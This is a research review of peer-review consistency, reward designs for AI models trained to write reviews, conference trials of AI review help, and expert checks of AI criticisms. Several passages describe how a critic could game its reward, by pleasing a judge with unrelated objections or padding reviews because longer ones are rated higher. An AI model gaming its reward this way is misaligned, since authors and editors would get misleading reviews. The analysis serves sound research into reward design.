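That NeurIPS experiment, run in 2021, repeated one from 2014. Each time, the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the 2014 experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 one.

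| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About half | 50.6% |

Matching a committee's decision to accept or reject a paper is therefore a poor reward for a critic. In 2021, the committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average, so a critic that recommended rejecting everything would have matched a committee's decision 77.3% of the time. A second committee of experts matched it 77.0% of the time. A developer could correct for this by giving the accepted papers as a group the same weight as the rejected ones. The critic that rejects everything would then score 50% and the second committee about 67%, so the reward would still carry some signal, but not much.

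*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) reports that no conference has repeated the experiment since 2021. Huang instead used public scores to simulate pairs of committees for ICLR from 2017 to 2025, and estimated that they would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over those years. This evidence is observational, and the method somewhat overstated committees' consistency when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment.

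Scores are a better reward than decisions because averaging removes some of the noise. Cortes and Lawrence treat each score as a sum:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's personal opinion of this paper

In the 2014 data, the variance was 1.28 for the shared part of the scores, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for personal opinion. After correcting for leniency, personal opinion therefore made up about half of the variation in a single reviewer's scores. Averaging the scores of four reviewers reduces the variance from personal opinion to 1.27/4, or about 0.32, and the shared part then makes up 80% of the variance in the corrected average. A critic trained to predict average scores would have a target with fairly little noise.

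But the target is whatever reviewers have in common, which may not be correctness. Cortes and Lawrence note that two committees that accepted papers by counting their references would be consistent and still wrong. They also compared the reviewers' scores with citations about seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but anyone who wants to use both scores and citations as rewards has to explain why the two are uncorrelated among accepted papers.

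*APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models agree with each other more than human committees do, but this may only mean that the models share mistakes. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller (2026) compared up to eight models from different families with the human reviewers of 1,404 conference submissions. Each model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. Yet all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. Their combined reviews also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans had raised. During a rebuttal and a discussion, the models' scores moved together and the shared errors remained. Mueller tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions not to conform, but none both restored independent judgement and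 improved the scores.

### Models trained to write reviews

Researchers have trained several models to write reviews by reinforcement learning, mostly with rewards that combine agreement with human scores and a judge model's score for the text. *ReviewRL* (2025) rewards a review for a rating close to the average human rating, for the right format, and for a good score from a 14-billion-parameter judge that compares it with a reference review. For some papers, the reference is another model's summary of the human reviews. In its second stage of training, *ProReviewer* counts a judge's score for technical depth and grounding in the paper twice as much as agreement with human scores.

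A critic can earn the two parts of such a reward separately. It could predict a low rating because the paper looks weak, and please the judge with technical objections unrelated to that weakness. Grading the objections on grounding helps, because each must then rest on something in the paper. But it wouldn't stop the knowledge critique, because its facts are right.

The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes two other designs. REMOR scores a review on qualities such as criticism, relevance and useful suggestions, without using a human verdict on the paper under review. CycleReviewer learns to imitate human scores, and its scores then reward a second model that writes papers. If CycleReviewer has learned to score papers by their polish, the second model will learn to write polished papers. *REM-CTX* (2026) extends REMOR by also rewarding reviews that correspond to the paper's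 figures and to information about its novelty, but its dataset contains only 234 papers.

*ActReview* (2026) comes closest to rewarding single objections. It draws on rebuttals for its training data and uses a separate rubric for each weakness in each paper. A general rubric may reward any call for "additional experiments", even if the paper needs a comparison with an existing method and the reviewer asks for a different experiment. A specific rubric can reward only the request for that comparison, but its writer must already know the weakness, so this reward is better at teaching a critic to explain known flaws than to find new ones.

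To test whether any of these rewards makes a model's objections more valid, experts would need to check its objections before and after training. The expert studies described below tested general-purpose models, so they can't be used to tell whether the rewards do this.

### What the conference trials measured

The largest randomised trial of AI help for reviewers took place at ICLR 2025. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews to receive comments from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The system looked for vague criticism, questions that the submitted paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the conference organisers saw the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

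Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Selection for feedback made reviews about 14 words longer on average and authors' rebuttals 6% longer. Papers whose reviews were selected had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, against 30.8% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Two AI researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89% of 100 cases. The 89% is not a randomised result, because they compared only reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions.

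The system mostly made criticism more specific, which doesn't make it more valid. In one case, a reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed out that the paper already gave results for Llama 2, so the reviewer asked about Llama 3 with a particular dataset instead. A reward for specificity would count the new question as an improvement, even though the reviewer had simply replaced a question the paper already answered with another request.

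The AAAI-26 conference added a clearly labelled AI review to all 22,977 papers that reached full review. The AI reviews contained no scores and replaced no human reviewers. For *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about reviews on a scale from −2 to 2.

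| Statement about the review | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raises points not considered before | +0.61 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |
| Contains technical errors itself | 0.22 worse |
| Overemphasises minor issues | 0.38 worse |

About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among committee members, 49% thought the AI review had missed something that a human would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

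This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group, and people chose whether to answer. They also knew which reviews came from AI. Authors gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews but 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, so if authors rate more harshly, part of the gap comes from who answered. Still, respondents thought the AI reviews were better at finding errors and worse at judging which ones matter. Training a critic on ratings of thoroughness would do little to improve its judgement of which errors matter.

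ICML 2026 ran a randomised trial comparing a ban on reviewers' use of language models with a looser rule, which let reviewers use models to understand the paper and polish their text but not to evaluate it. Kim, Deng and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to either rule and randomly moved 10% of them to reviewers under the ban. The rest could have reviewers under the looser rule. The ban made almost no difference to acceptance rates (27.0% with it and 26.5% without) or average scores (3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale). In a later survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model anyway. Because even the looser rule prohibited AI criticism, the trial provides little evidence about whether such criticism is useful.

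Reviews under the looser rule were about 7% longer, and area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, rated them slightly higher. Kim, Deng and colleagues found that adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings. Across all the papers in this comparison, an extra 1,000 characters was associated with a rating 0.20 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Longer reviews could simply be better, but Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that the experimenters had padded without adding useful information. An AI critic rewarded according to such ratings would therefore learn to pad its reviews.

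For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS designed a trial that tests AI help more directly. For each paper, the trial randomly assigns reviewers who opt in to work alone, consult a language model freely, or consult it with structured guidance. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them, so labels can't bias their judgment. But the outcome is still an area chair's opinion of the review, and length could impress the chairs as easily as before.

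### Experts who checked the objections one by one

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested validity directly in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They split reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals into 2,960 separate criticisms, and 45 scientists in matching fields spent 469 hours rating them. A criticism counted as correct if its main point was true and clearly stated. The scientists then judged whether each correct criticism was significant and, if it mattered at all, whether it came with enough evidence.

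| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

Across the three models, about 16% of AI criticisms were false or unclear, 8% were correct but not worth raising, 24% were marginal and 52% were significant. The models made more false objections than the best human reviewer, but fewer trivial ones. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged almost nine, which may explain part of the difference in trivial points. The scientists could probably tell which reviews were AI-written, because those had a distinctive format with quotations after each claim.

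The ratings are less reliable for identifying incorrect criticisms. Two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct for 86% of the 908 they both rated, but mostly because they both called 743 correct. They both called only about 36 incorrect, and disagreed on about 129. When one scientist judged a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only a little over a third of the time. A single expert's verdict would therefore be a noisy way to penalise spurious critiques, even when the expert works in the right field. The LMCA panel reached much closer agreement, but only after hours of discussion.

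This also affects how developers should choose a model to replace the experts. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists on correctness 87.9% of the time, about as often as the scientists agreed with each other. But a judge that called every criticism correct would have agreed with the scientists about 89% of the time, so the figure doesn't show that the model can recognise a false objection, which is what a reward for validity requires.

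Many of the false objections were plausible. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models. The bias is real, but the paper describes a calibration procedure that deals with it. The scientists made 37 comments about models claiming that something was missing when the paper contained it. A verifier could catch these errors by searching the text. The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that the models didn't know what a field considers normal. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. This was true, but experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, normally keep such material internal, which a verifier couldn't learn by searching the paper.

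The study is also evidence against rewarding a critic for making the same points as a human reviewer. Only about 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another's review of the same paper, so a second expert would fail such a test most of the time. A quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. Under a reward for matching, these correct criticisms would count as mistakes. The models also repeated each other much more than humans did, with about 21% of the pairs of criticisms from two different models making the same point, compared with about 3% for two humans.

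King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, obtained a more favourable result with a newer model. They had Claude Opus 4.8 review 124 manuscripts from a Harvard service that pays experts well to review drafts, and GPT-5.5 compared the AI and human reviews. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that when GPT-5.5 could also read the manuscript, it chose the AI review over the human one in at least 132 of 134 pairs. Three former journal editors each compared ten pairs without knowing which review came from AI, and also usually preferred the AI review. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human ones.

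This contradicts Kim, Yoon and colleagues' finding that the best human reviewers were more accurate than AI. The newer model may be better, but the manuscripts and the methods of checking also differed. King and Worthington didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers. Their editors made only 30 judgements, so most of the evidence is another model's judgements.

A less favourable study found that results varied widely between models. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles already published in leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. Overall, 75.6% of the reviews called for major revision or rejection, but the rate ranged from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another. Published papers can have serious flaws, so a harsh verdict isn't necessarily wrong, but a model that gives the same verdict on all 200 provides no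 information about any of them. When Hamroun planted one flaw in each article, the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the planted flaws, so a model that gave harsh verdicts could still miss a serious flaw.

### From empirical papers to arguments

AI reviewers may lose much of their advantage over human reviewers on conceptual writing. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, the scientists made 132 comments about what the models did better than people. Of these, 45 praised the models' attention to statistics and methods, and 28 praised the models for reading the authors' code, which human reviewers rarely have time to do. A philosophical essay usually has no data or code. In the honesty proposal, skill with statistics would help a model find the sample-size flaw but not the checkability flaw.

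The models' main weakness, misjudging how much a problem matters, would probably be more harmful in philosophy. An empirical field has conventions about sample sizes and published data, and a critic could learn them from enough past reviews. Philosophers have fewer such conventions, and they often disagree about whether an objection matters. But some of the models' errors came from losing track of long papers with many supplementary files, and short position texts like those in LMCA would cause fewer of these.

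Some of King and Worthington's manuscripts are purely qualitative studies or formal mathematical models, which are closer to conceptual work than most of what other researchers have tested. ICML has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view about what the field should do, and it received 743 of them in 2026. These papers would have been a good test of AI criticism of arguments, but ICML banned all the track's reviewers from using language models and left the track out of its trial.
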